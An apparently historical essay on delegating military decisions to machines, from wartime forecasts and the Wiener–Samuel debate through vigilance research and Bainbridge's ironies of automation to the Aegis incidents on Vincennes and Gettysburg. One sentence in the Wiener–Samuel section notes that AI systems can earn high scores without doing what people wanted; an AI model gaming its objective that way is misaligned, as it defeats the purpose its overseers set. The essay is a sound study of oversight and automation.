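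Arnold was wrong mainly about the date. The next American war began in Korea five years after his forecast, and pilots flew in it. American forces did not fire a missile from an uncrewed aircraft in combat until 2001. Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones, but pilots still fly there. His forecast was also about removing crews, which is different from delegating decisions to machines, because a person on the ground steers many of these drones by radio and chooses what they hit.

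Vannevar Bush, by contrast, underestimated how soon long-range missiles would arrive. Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds* (1964) quotes his complaint of December 1945 about people who wrote of a 3,000-mile rocket that could carry an atomic bomb to a chosen city. Bush did not think anyone in the world knew how to build one, and he was confident that nobody would "for a very long period of time to come". Other experts disagreed. The aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán was preparing reports for Arnold, and the edition by Gorn and von Kármán includes an illustration of a 6,000-mile rocket. Even a columnist in The Spectator had written in August 1944 that the range of pilotless weapons could grow almost indefinitely.

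The US Air Force began a crash programme for such a missile, the Atlas, in May 1954. The programme went badly at first, with five failures in a row in 1959, but a crew took over the first operational Atlas late that year. The Soviet Union had tested a missile of similar range in 1957. Bush had named no date, so nobody can say exactly how wrong he was. But he had wanted the public to leave such missiles out of their thinking, and both countries had them within 14 years.

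Bush was probably right given what anyone knew in 1945, but he assumed that the bomb would stay much the same. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the government, argued that nuclear explosives could be made compact enough for a missile. With a hydrogen bomb, a missile could miss by a mile or more and still destroy a city, so engineers no longer needed the precision that Bush had thought out of reach. Time magazine partly blames arguments like Bush's for the late start on missiles. Because he was in charge of research, his forecast could hold back the work and so appear correct for a while.

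### Britain plans to replace the fighter

In April 1957 the British defence minister, Duncan Sandys, published a policy paper on the future of the armed forces. Missiles fired from the ground would "in due course, replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command", as quoted in the Royal Aeronautical Society's *The 1957 Defence White Paper Cancelled Projects*. Sandys thought the air force was unlikely to need any fighter more advanced than the P1, which became the Lightning, so he planned to stop work on later types.

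*The H-bomber will always get through*, a post on the history blog Airminded, sets out Sandys's reasoning. An official study in 1955 had estimated that ten hydrogen bombs could cause 12 million civilian casualties in Britain, so fighters would have to stop almost every bomber to be worth having. Once ballistic missiles replaced the bombers, fighters could not stop the attack at all. Sandys also had orders to save £100 million. He concluded that Britain should spend its money on deterring an attack.

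Sandys was more careful in Parliament than his reputation suggests, telling MPs that the change would be gradual and that crewed aircraft would keep a wide variety of roles. Two months earlier the air minister, George Ward, had said that bombers would threaten Britain "for a long time yet", according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates. But that November, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sandys told MPs that recent developments had "strikingly confirmed" his policy.

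He was broadly right about nuclear bombers, since missiles on submarines took over their job from the air force in 1969. He was wrong about fighters because he treated them only as a way to shoot down nuclear bombers. A missile could do that, but it could not fly alongside an unknown aircraft to identify it, or support troops in a small war abroad. Governments later recognised these other uses, and Britain helped develop the Typhoon, a crewed fighter.

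The mistake ended fewer aircraft projects than aviation enthusiasts often suppose. The minister of supply told MPs that the policy had ended three military projects: a supersonic bomber, a supersonic fighter and a research aircraft. The historian Tony Buttler points out that three other aircraft whose loss people often blame on Sandys had been cancelled before he started writing the policy.

### The automated battlefield

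General William Westmoreland commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968 and then became the Army's chief of staff. In a speech in October 1969, reprinted as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that computers, data links and automatic fire control would let an army find, track and target its enemies almost instantly. "No more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield," he said.

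Westmoreland's argument started from a real problem in Vietnam, where American troops had plenty of helicopters and guns but often could not find the enemy, so infantry spent much of their time searching. Since 1967 the Army had been planning to use new sensors across the battlefield. He reasoned that if commanders always knew where the enemy was, and the first shot nearly always hit, they would need far fewer soldiers to hold the enemy in place. He expected people to object that infantry were still doing most of the fighting, and answered that only a few visionaries had seen the promise of the clumsy tanks of the First World War.

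Igloo White was the system closest to his description. Aircraft dropped sensors that picked up sound and ground vibration along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. The signals went to a computer centre in Thailand, where staff used them to choose targets for bombers.

In July 1970 Senator William Proxmire objected that the sensors could not distinguish soldiers from women and children. A hostile and often sarcastic article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972) describes the Senate hearings that followed. General John Deane accepted that a sensor would not identify anyone unless it picked up voices that a listener could recognise as the enemy's. He relied on commanders to know where their own forces were, and believed that those in doubt would not fire. A major admitted to trouble with false alarms, and said the staff now called one a "non targetable activation".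 Salt spray had set off the same kind of sensor at President Nixon's house in Florida. Senators also disagreed about what the programme had cost. Proxmire said over $2 billion and the chairman of the Armed Services Committee said $1.685 billion, while the subcommittee found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion.

Deane's answer is the important one for delegation because it makes the commander entirely responsible for identification, when he may have only the sensor's signal to go on. On a trail in Laos with no friendly troops nearby, knowing where his own forces were would not help him tell whether a group on foot were soldiers or villagers.

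North Vietnam still moved enough troops and tanks south to launch a major offensive in the spring of 1972, and infantry were still searching for their enemies when Westmoreland's ten years ended. Something close to what he pictured appeared in Ukraine after 2022, more than forty years later than he predicted. Drones there watch the front day and night and can attack a soldier in the open within minutes. He had also imagined that only American forces would have the sensors, but in Ukraine both sides have them, and infantry still have to hold the ground.

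### Wiener refuses to help with missiles

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent part of the Second World War trying to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* traces the science of feedback that Wiener called cybernetics to this anti-aircraft work. Feedback means using the result of an action to correct the next one, as the Mark 24 torpedo did when it steered towards a sound.

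After the war, a Boeing researcher asked Wiener for a copy of one of his wartime reports for work on guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect civilians at home.

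Wiener fairly described the V-1 and V-2, which could hardly hit anything smaller than a city, but he was wrong about the kind of weapon missiles would become. Better guidance, which he refused to help develop, produced missiles that could hit a single ship, bridge or radar, and others that shot down aircraft on their way to bomb cities. Nuclear-armed missiles fit his description best, and no country has fired one in war.

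Wiener's refusal did not resolve the moral problem even for him, as Boeing could get the mathematics elsewhere. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that those who had contributed to the new science were in a moral position that was "not very comfortable".

### A machine too fast to interrupt

Wiener (1960) made a more general argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal Science. He began by attacking the common reassurance that, because nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in, people can always step in and change what it is doing.

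Wiener thought the inference failed because of speed. He accepted that people could in principle understand any machine they built, but they might take far longer to understand it than it took to finish its task. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before the driver has had time to see the wall and react.

Machines that learn made the difficulty worse. His example was a program for checkers (draughts). A simple program gives each possible move a score, which in outline looks like this:

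score = w₁ × pieces gained + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × command of the board

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each factor counts, and the program picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also analyzes past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the games it won. Its programmer chooses the factors but not the final weights. According to Wiener, such programs could beat the person who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

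Wiener then argued that to stop a machine in time, a person has to know when to use an off switch as well as have one. He compared lacking that knowledge to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because his nerves do not signal where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example shows that a harmless-looking instruction can ruin the person who gave it if nobody checks the results. It does not really illustrate speed, since bottles pile up slowly and anyone could have counted them.

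Wiener's military example was a nuclear war fought at the push of a button. Engineers could not train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but leave the country destroyed. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

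### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the best-known checkers program of the day, and it had indeed learned to beat him. His reply appeared in Science that September, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces its main passage. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," and that it has no will. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. Apart from the occasional malfunction, its output contains only what people have put in. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

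Samuel, who knew the program better than anyone, did not change his mind. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised an early paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with later ones such as the 1960 article. In a covering letter, he admitted that he had found it hard to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much.

### Testing the two arguments

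Samuel was right that machines do not rebel. His view also holds people responsible, which matters when an institution wants to blame its equipment. But Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having a will. He illustrated it with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom nearly drowns the boy by fetching water as he ordered.

The weakness in Samuel's reply is the word "intentions", which can mean what the programmer wanted or what the programmer wrote down. These had often differed in much simpler machines. Navies wanted contact mines to sink enemy warships, but their mines also sank Chinese fishing boats. The prototype homing torpedo chased a fishing boat because its circuit was designed to steer towards the loudest propeller. Both weapons worked as designed, but nobody intended these results. Samuel allowed for machines that malfunction and machines that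 follow their instructions, but not for the harm a machine can do by following its instructions. Engineers now find the same problem in AI systems that earn a high score without doing what people wanted.

Wiener's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis, because he told people to be quite sure of the purpose but gave no method for becoming sure. A purpose such as national survival is also hard to write down as a score. The engineers behind the Mark 24 had been more practical. Since the torpedo could not recognise a German submarine, they gave it a cruder purpose and relied on its depth ceiling and short running time to limit the harm. Such limits help even when the purpose is slightly wrong, although the two accidents with HMS *Biter*'s aircraft show that they can fail.

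Wiener handled technical forecasts cautiously and well. He reported that friends in the field expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but declined to guess himself. The computer Belle earned the rank of master 23 years later, in 1983.

### Mackworth's clock

Before Wiener asked whether a person could stop a machine in time, psychologists had begun to ask whether the person would notice that anything was wrong. During the war the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators on long anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts, and wanted to know how long a watch should last. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, studied the problem with a specially made clock and published the results in 1948 as "The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search".

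The clock had a plain white face and a single black pointer, which moved one small step every second and took 100 steps to go round. When the pointer jumped two steps at once, the watcher had to press a key. Each half-hour contained 12 double jumps at irregular intervals, from 45 seconds to 10 minutes apart. A two-hour watch therefore contained 48 double jumps, or roughly one in every 150 movements.

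| Part of the watch | Double jumps missed |
|---|---|
| First half-hour | 16% |
| Second half-hour | 26% |
| Third half-hour | 27% |
| Fourth half-hour | 28% |

Most of the decline came early, so even an hour's watch was too long. Even fresh watchers missed about two of the first 12 signals, although they were looking for nothing else. Mackworth found that performance held up if people worked in alternate half-hours, and that it recovered for a time after a telephone message urging them to do better. Telling watchers immediately whether they had caught or missed a signal also helped a great deal, but this is seldom possible outside a laboratory because someone would already have to know the right answer.

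The test was duller than most real work, and later researchers often found smaller declines when the task was more varied. But a real watcher may wait weeks for a signal, while Mackworth's volunteers never waited more than ten minutes.

### Fitts divides the work

In 1951 Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, edited a report for the National Research Council on how to design air traffic control. The report listed what people and machines each did better, and the list is still famous among engineers.

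| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Doing many different things at once |
| Storing large amounts of information and recalling what is relevant | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning from examples to a general rule | Calculating, and reasoning from a rule to a case |
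| Exercising judgement | |

Much of the left-hand column is now out of date. Computers store far more than any person, and they match or beat people at many kinds of pattern recognition. Fitts and his colleagues were describing the machines of 1951, so it was a mistake to treat the list as permanent.

The same report gave a warning that has lasted better, advising great caution in assuming that people could successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. Designers could easily follow the list and ignore the warning. But if engineers give machines every task that machines do better, people are left to watch the machines, which Mackworth had just shown people do badly.

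### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked out the consequences of automation in a five-page 1983 article, "Ironies of Automation". She drew her examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

She began with the designer, who often automates a job because human operators are slow and make mistakes. But designers make mistakes too, and the operators have to deal with them. The designer also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks that were too difficult to automate, a collection nobody would have designed as a job. In a highly automated plant, the two remaining tasks are checking that the system is working and taking over when it isn't.

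Taking over from a machine requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has only watched for several years may have become an inexperienced one. He usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, so he needs more than ordinary skill just when his has declined. He also needs to know the state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator called to an emergency doesn't have that time.

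Watching is no easier, and she cited Mackworth's finding that even a motivated person cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information in less time, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good control system may also hide a growing fault from him by compensating for it until it no longer can.

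The most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge recommended regular practice by hand or on simulators, and machines whose failures are obvious. She thought the automatic response had to be reliable for processes that go wrong too fast for anyone to intervene and that nobody can simply shut down. If designers could not make it reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her conclusion is firmer than Wiener's because it includes the possibility that the right answer is not to delegate.

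An accident in June 2009 closely matched her description. Ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. They lost control and did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes later. Still, flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated it. Bainbridge's argument concerns the accidents that still happen, and she did not deny that automation can reduce the total number.

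### The verdicts on the forecasts

Among the military forecasters, Arnold and Westmoreland expected change too soon and Bush expected it too late. Only Sandys was badly wrong about the kind of change. Predictions that a machine would perform a task were more accurate than predictions that people would then stop doing the wider job. Pilots and infantry kept their jobs longer than forecast because those jobs involved more than the forecasters had counted.

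Proxmire's objection described the sensors accurately, as Deane effectively admitted. Nobody counted how many civilians died in strikes that the sensors prompted, so we don't know whether his fear came true.

Wiener's fear of a machine that follows the wrong purpose describes accidents with mines and torpedoes very well, but those happened before he wrote, so he did not predict them. His warning about a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war cannot be judged, because no government has announced building one. Samuel's reassurance was literally true, but it would not have protected the crew of a neutral steamer from a mine or torpedo.

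The psychologists' forecast is the most precise of the confirmed fears. They identified the harm and how it would come about, and they relied on measurements that other people could repeat. Their forecast also reached the people who most needed it, since air forces and aviation authorities had paid for much of the research. In 1992 the psychologist John Hawley gave the US Army a similar warning about its Patriot crews. In 1983, the year of Bainbridge's article, the US Navy commissioned USS *Ticonderoga*, the first cruiser with the Aegis system. The ship's crew would have to supervise a machine that could fire faster than they could check it.

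## The Aegis ship defence system

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles. The US Navy expected much heavier attacks in a war with the Soviet Union, whose bombers, ships and submarines could fire dozens of missiles at an aircraft carrier within minutes. A missile skimming the waves at 600 knots covers ten nautical miles a minute, so a ship that detects it at 15 miles has 90 seconds to recognise it, choose a weapon and hit it. On older ships sailors did much of this by hand. Those ships also had to keep a guidance radar pointed at each target while their missile flew towards it, and most had only two to four such radars, so a bigger raid would get through.

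The Navy's answer was Aegis, which had been in development for more than a decade when USS *Ticonderoga* brought it into service.

### How the system works

The Aegis radar has four flat panels fixed to the ship's superstructure. It steers its beams electronically instead of turning an aerial, so it can follow more than a hundred objects at once and recheck a threatening one almost immediately. A tracking computer gives each object a number and combines the radar's measurements with IFF replies and with reports that other ships send by data link. Another computer works out which missiles can reach which targets, and when. The ship's missiles fly most of the way on their own, with corrections by radio, and need a guidance radar only for the last few seconds. A cruiser can therefore switch its four guidance radars among many more than four targets.

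The crew controls the computers through stored rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine". If an object's range, height, speed and identity fall within the bounds set by a rule, the computer labels it, sounds an alert or, under some rules, attacks it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists some of the rules that the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had switched on that July, though censors blacked out others. One rule labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The airliner that *Vincennes* shot down never exceeded 400 knots, so this rule did not apply to it.

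Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings for firing Aegis weapons. In manual, people carry out each step. The next two settings automate progressively more of the preparation but are still semi-automatic. Only the fourth, Auto-Special, is automatic, letting the ship fire at anything that matches the rule. A physical key can block all launches in any setting. Navy crews generally keep Auto-Special for attacks too heavy to handle otherwise, whereas the Army's Patriot batteries relied much more on automatic mode in 2003.

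Many warships, with or without Aegis, carry Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun for threats within a mile or so of the ship. Phalanx has its own automatic mode.

### Promises, tests and warnings

*Ticonderoga* entered service with the slogan "Stand by, Admiral Gorshkov: Aegis is at sea", addressed to the head of the Soviet navy. But Herbert Lin, a physicist, reported in Scientific American in December 1985 that faulty software had made the ship miss more than a third of its targets in its first firing trials. It had also never faced more than three targets at once, although the Navy had bought the system to deal with about 20.

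The main critic in Congress was Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican and former fighter pilot, who accused the Navy of overselling the results and asked for harder tests. The Navy replied that it had found the causes of the misses. It repeated the firings in 1984, with much better results, and went on buying the ships. This was a fair answer to doubts about whether the missiles could hit their targets, but it did not settle whether Aegis could cope with a mass attack, because target drones are expensive and a navy can't safely fire 20 of them at a ship full of people.

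Most of this argument was about whether Aegis would hit enough enemies, but computer scientists worried more about whom such machines would attack. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, of the new group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, criticised a Pentagon plan to apply artificial intelligence to war, including managing naval battles. They argued that a computer handles the situations its designers thought of, but war produces others that nobody can test for in advance. Faster weapons would leave people less time to catch errors.

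Smith developed the point a year later in "The Limits of Correctness". A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification rests on a simplified model of the world, which may be wrong. He gave the example of an American radar in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960. The radar was working and had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not thought about.

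### USS *Stark*, May 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. *Stark* did not have Aegis but had a Phalanx gun, which the crew had left on standby. By several accounts, an operator had also silenced the audible alarm on the ship's radar-warning receiver because it kept going off.

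The crew had known about the jet for a good while, but Iraqi aircraft often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran and had never attacked an American one. Keeping Phalanx out of automatic mode was also normal in waters full of friendly and neutral aircraft. The mistake was to leave it that way after the jet turned towards the ship. The Navy blamed the captain and the officer who was in charge of the weapons that evening, and both left the service.

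After the attack, American commanders received revised rules of engagement. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the new rules did not require captains to wait until someone shot at them, and gave them an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. A notice also warned airlines that aircraft that did not answer American warships might be at risk.

### Seven minutes on USS *Vincennes*

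*Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser under Captain William Rogers, reached the Gulf in May 1988. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's chief historian, reports that the head of the Navy had objected to sending her. Aegis ships were designed for the open ocean, and none had operated in such confined waters before.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired near the ship's helicopter. Rogers chased them into Iranian waters and opened fire at 9:43, ship's time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force also used the airport, and the flight's route passed over the gun battle.

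The investigators recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with the crew's testimony. Ranges in the table are in nautical miles, and heights come from Aegis data or from radio warnings that matched it.

| Ship's time | Range | Height | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | 900 ft | An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 9:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable |
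| 9:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The ship sent its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The supervisor reported a possible F-14, an Iranian fighter |
| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship told the task force commander that it meant to fire at 20 miles |
| 9:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers held his fire; some operators thought the aircraft was descending |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | An operator began calling out its range at every pause on the circuit, and soon a falling height |
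| 9:54 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Rogers turned the firing key at five seconds past the minute |
| 9:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first of two missiles hit |

The label "assumed enemy" came from a standing order to apply it to every aircraft leaving Iran. A sailor carried out this order much as the computer would carry out a stored rule.

The report of an F-14 came from a misleading IFF reading. Airliners and military aircraft both reply to a signal called Mode III, and Flight 655 did so correctly throughout. Only military aircraft use Mode II. To question an aircraft, the supervisor placed an electronic window over its position on his display, but the window did not move with the aircraft. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Radio signals were travelling unusually far over the sea that day, and the ship picked up a genuine Mode II reply from another aircraft,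 probably a military one on the ground. The reply contained a code the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computer never attached it to Flight 655, but the report of an F-14 spread through the control room within seconds.

The crew did not catch the mistake from the timetable. Cox blames the dim light, the half-hour difference between the ship's clock and the airport's, and the flight's late departure. One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

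Rogers was still fighting the gunboats. A shell had stuck in the forward gun, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other one, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. He expected his air-warfare adviser to watch the aircraft for him. The adviser was listening to an operator further down the chain, who by the end was shouting that the contact was descending and speeding up, when it was still climbing and gaining speed only gradually.

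The crew sent warnings on the military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and sent three on the civil one. USS *Sides*, a frigate 18 miles away, added a fourth. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control to be listening. The warnings were also addressed to an "unknown aircraft", identified by its course and speed, so even if he heard them, he might not have realised they were meant for him.

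Aegis was not in automatic mode, and if anything its procedure slowed the crew down. The officer at the anti-air console kept pressing buttons in the wrong order, and another operator asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system assigned one. The missiles launched 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key and killed all 290 people on the airliner.

*Vincennes* reported that day that the target was at 7,800 feet and descending. The airliner did not descend through that height until about half a minute after the missile hit it.

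### Who or what made the mistake

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis had worked excellently and that nobody on board had been negligent. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently, given what his crew told him and the time he had. Fogarty thought that stress and "scenario fulfillment" had led the operator, once convinced that he was watching an attack, to distort the evidence to fit that belief. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

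His superiors agreed about the captain but differed on the details. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, harshly criticised the air-warfare adviser, who could have seen the airliner's true height by glancing at the console in front of him. The adviser had told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false reports of a descent were decisive. He put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and pointed out that the Navy had never claimed that Aegis could identify an aircraft's type.

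"Human error" is an accurate but incomplete explanation, and the same file contains much of the evidence that the crew's equipment also contributed. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read changing digits on a small display and remember the earlier ones. The IFF window did not follow the aircraft unless someone moved it. Too many people were using the internal voice circuit, and it was hard to hear on. Crowe himself recommended redesigning the displays, and Fogarty wanted the IFF window to follow the aircraft automatically.

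The crew's organisation made things worse. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and given him the added job of radioing headquarters. That left the normal anti-air post to a less experienced officer. The operator who called out the false descent thought this officer was weak and began to take the lead himself. The formal chain of command placed two officers between that operator and the captain, but neither checked him.

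Cox offers a further explanation. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number *Sides* was using. Another ship soon gave 4474 to an American jet more than 100 miles away. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and received an answer that was true of the jet. Fogarty's team concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, but only because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Somebody could still have looked up the old number. The team's timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, when the jet was flying at 448 knots. *Vincennes* later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was really about 380. The similar speeds suggest that Cox may be right, though his explanation accounts better for the false speed than for the false height.

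The crew had some reason for suspicion. F-14s had been flying from Bandar Abbas about once a day, and Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave there that morning. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) explains that the burden of proof had for years been on the aircraft, and that one which failed to show it was friendly would almost certainly be attacked. That rule suits a battle in mid-ocean, but an airliner can satisfy it only by answering a call its pilots may not hear.

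David Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, was the only captain nearby who correctly decided that the contact was an airliner, although he had received the same warning of an F-14 and had a less capable radar. The contact was climbing, it gave off no fighter's radar signals, and it did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. Cox writes that Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the Aegis ship had a better picture than he did.

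As noted in the introduction, Boulanin and colleagues blamed this case on too little trust in the machine, and Work blamed it on overload. The tapes support Work's explanation better. The crew mostly failed to look at the Aegis data rather than rejecting it, and they trusted one machine reading, the stray Mode II signal, far too much.

### What psychologists told Congress

In October 1988 the House Armed Services Committee heard from several psychologists, including Richard Nisbett and Paul Slovic. They explained that people who expect an attack tend to interpret ambiguous signs as part of one, and that stress narrows their attention. They said these effects were well known and that designers and trainers could plan for them, but that telling crews to be more careful would not do much good.

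The Navy partly accepted this. In 1990 it began a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which put teams of officers through simulated incidents in waters like the Gulf. Researchers taught the teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it and to review their mistakes after each exercise, and the teams improved. The researchers also built an experimental display that plotted an aircraft's height over time and listed the evidence for and against the crew's current belief about it. Officers who used it asked each other fewer questions about what was going on. Although the participants knew that nobody would die, the display addressed two of the problems on *Vincennes*, where the crew could not see at a glance that the aircraft was climbing and nobody had the job of arguing that the supposed F-14 was an airliner.

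Training was part of the problem. In May 1988 *Vincennes* had practised near a busy air base in the Philippines, picking out 17 attacking aircraft from the other traffic. But the crew had mainly told friend from enemy by a coded military IFF signal, which airliners do not send. Fogarty recommended that some target drones fly like airliners in future training.

### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

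Just before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. The jet was returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* after refuelling other aircraft in flight, and the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The jet's two airmen ejected and survived. About a minute later, *Gettysburg* fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times.

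*Gettysburg* was the first ship of her class to complete a major modernisation, which included her air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. She was also in combat, and the carrier's group had just shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones.

The Navy released its inquiry in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The fullest account is TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes failing to match replies to the shared radar picture. Link 16, the data link friendly aircraft use to report their positions, was also unreliable and had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land. A radar aircraft overhead was having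 trouble with its own radar.

Each of these faults would have mattered less if the operators on duty had known about it. According to TWZ, the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the operators did not know that the IFF was not working. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared on their displays as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and because the operators thought the IFF was working, they had reason to take a missing reply seriously.

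Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the carrier group did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes after that.

The inquiry also blamed a lack of joint training. *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the whole group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and had rejoined three days earlier. Its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. A strike group official told investigators that they had never had a chance to try something, see it fail and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of training first among the causes, which also include a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake.

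Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. This verdict is much harsher than the one on Rogers, although *Gettysburg*'s equipment was in worse condition and nobody died. One difference is that investigators thought *Gettysburg*'s captain could have understood the faults and allowed for them. He left the ship in January 2025. Some reports say that the Navy relieved him, but officials described the change as routine and on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025).

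The software still needed fixing after the captain was blamed for the shooting. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships across the fleet, and TWZ reports that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting to correct faults in the system. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and lack of practice.

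### The verdicts on Aegis

The Navy had promised a system that could stop more missiles than a crew could handle by hand. In the Red Sea, its ships fought off Houthi missiles and drones for more than a year before the *Gettysburg* incident, and none of the ships was hit. Those attacks usually involved a few weapons at a time. Engineers designed Aegis to stop a massed Soviet salvo, and no one has fired anything like that at it, so neither the Navy's central promise nor the critics' fear that the system would fail has been tested.

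The attack on *Stark* only partly supports the Navy's belief that people alone would be too slow. The crew did react too late, but they had minutes to switch on a gun that could have fired by itself, and they left it off because they didn't think they needed it.

The computer scientists' fear that automated weapons would attack the wrong target was misplaced in the case of *Vincennes*. The harm was as bad as anything they had described, but the software had the right answer and the people did not use it. Smith's point about simplified models of the world fits better, if the standing order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an enemy counts as such a model. *Gettysburg* comes much closer to confirming the original fear, since faulty software removed the information that would have protected the jets, though a person still chose to fire.

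Bainbridge and earlier psychologists had expected people to have trouble supervising a fast machine and stepping in at the worst moment. The *Vincennes* incident confirmed this within five years of her article, although the crew were overloaded rather than bored.

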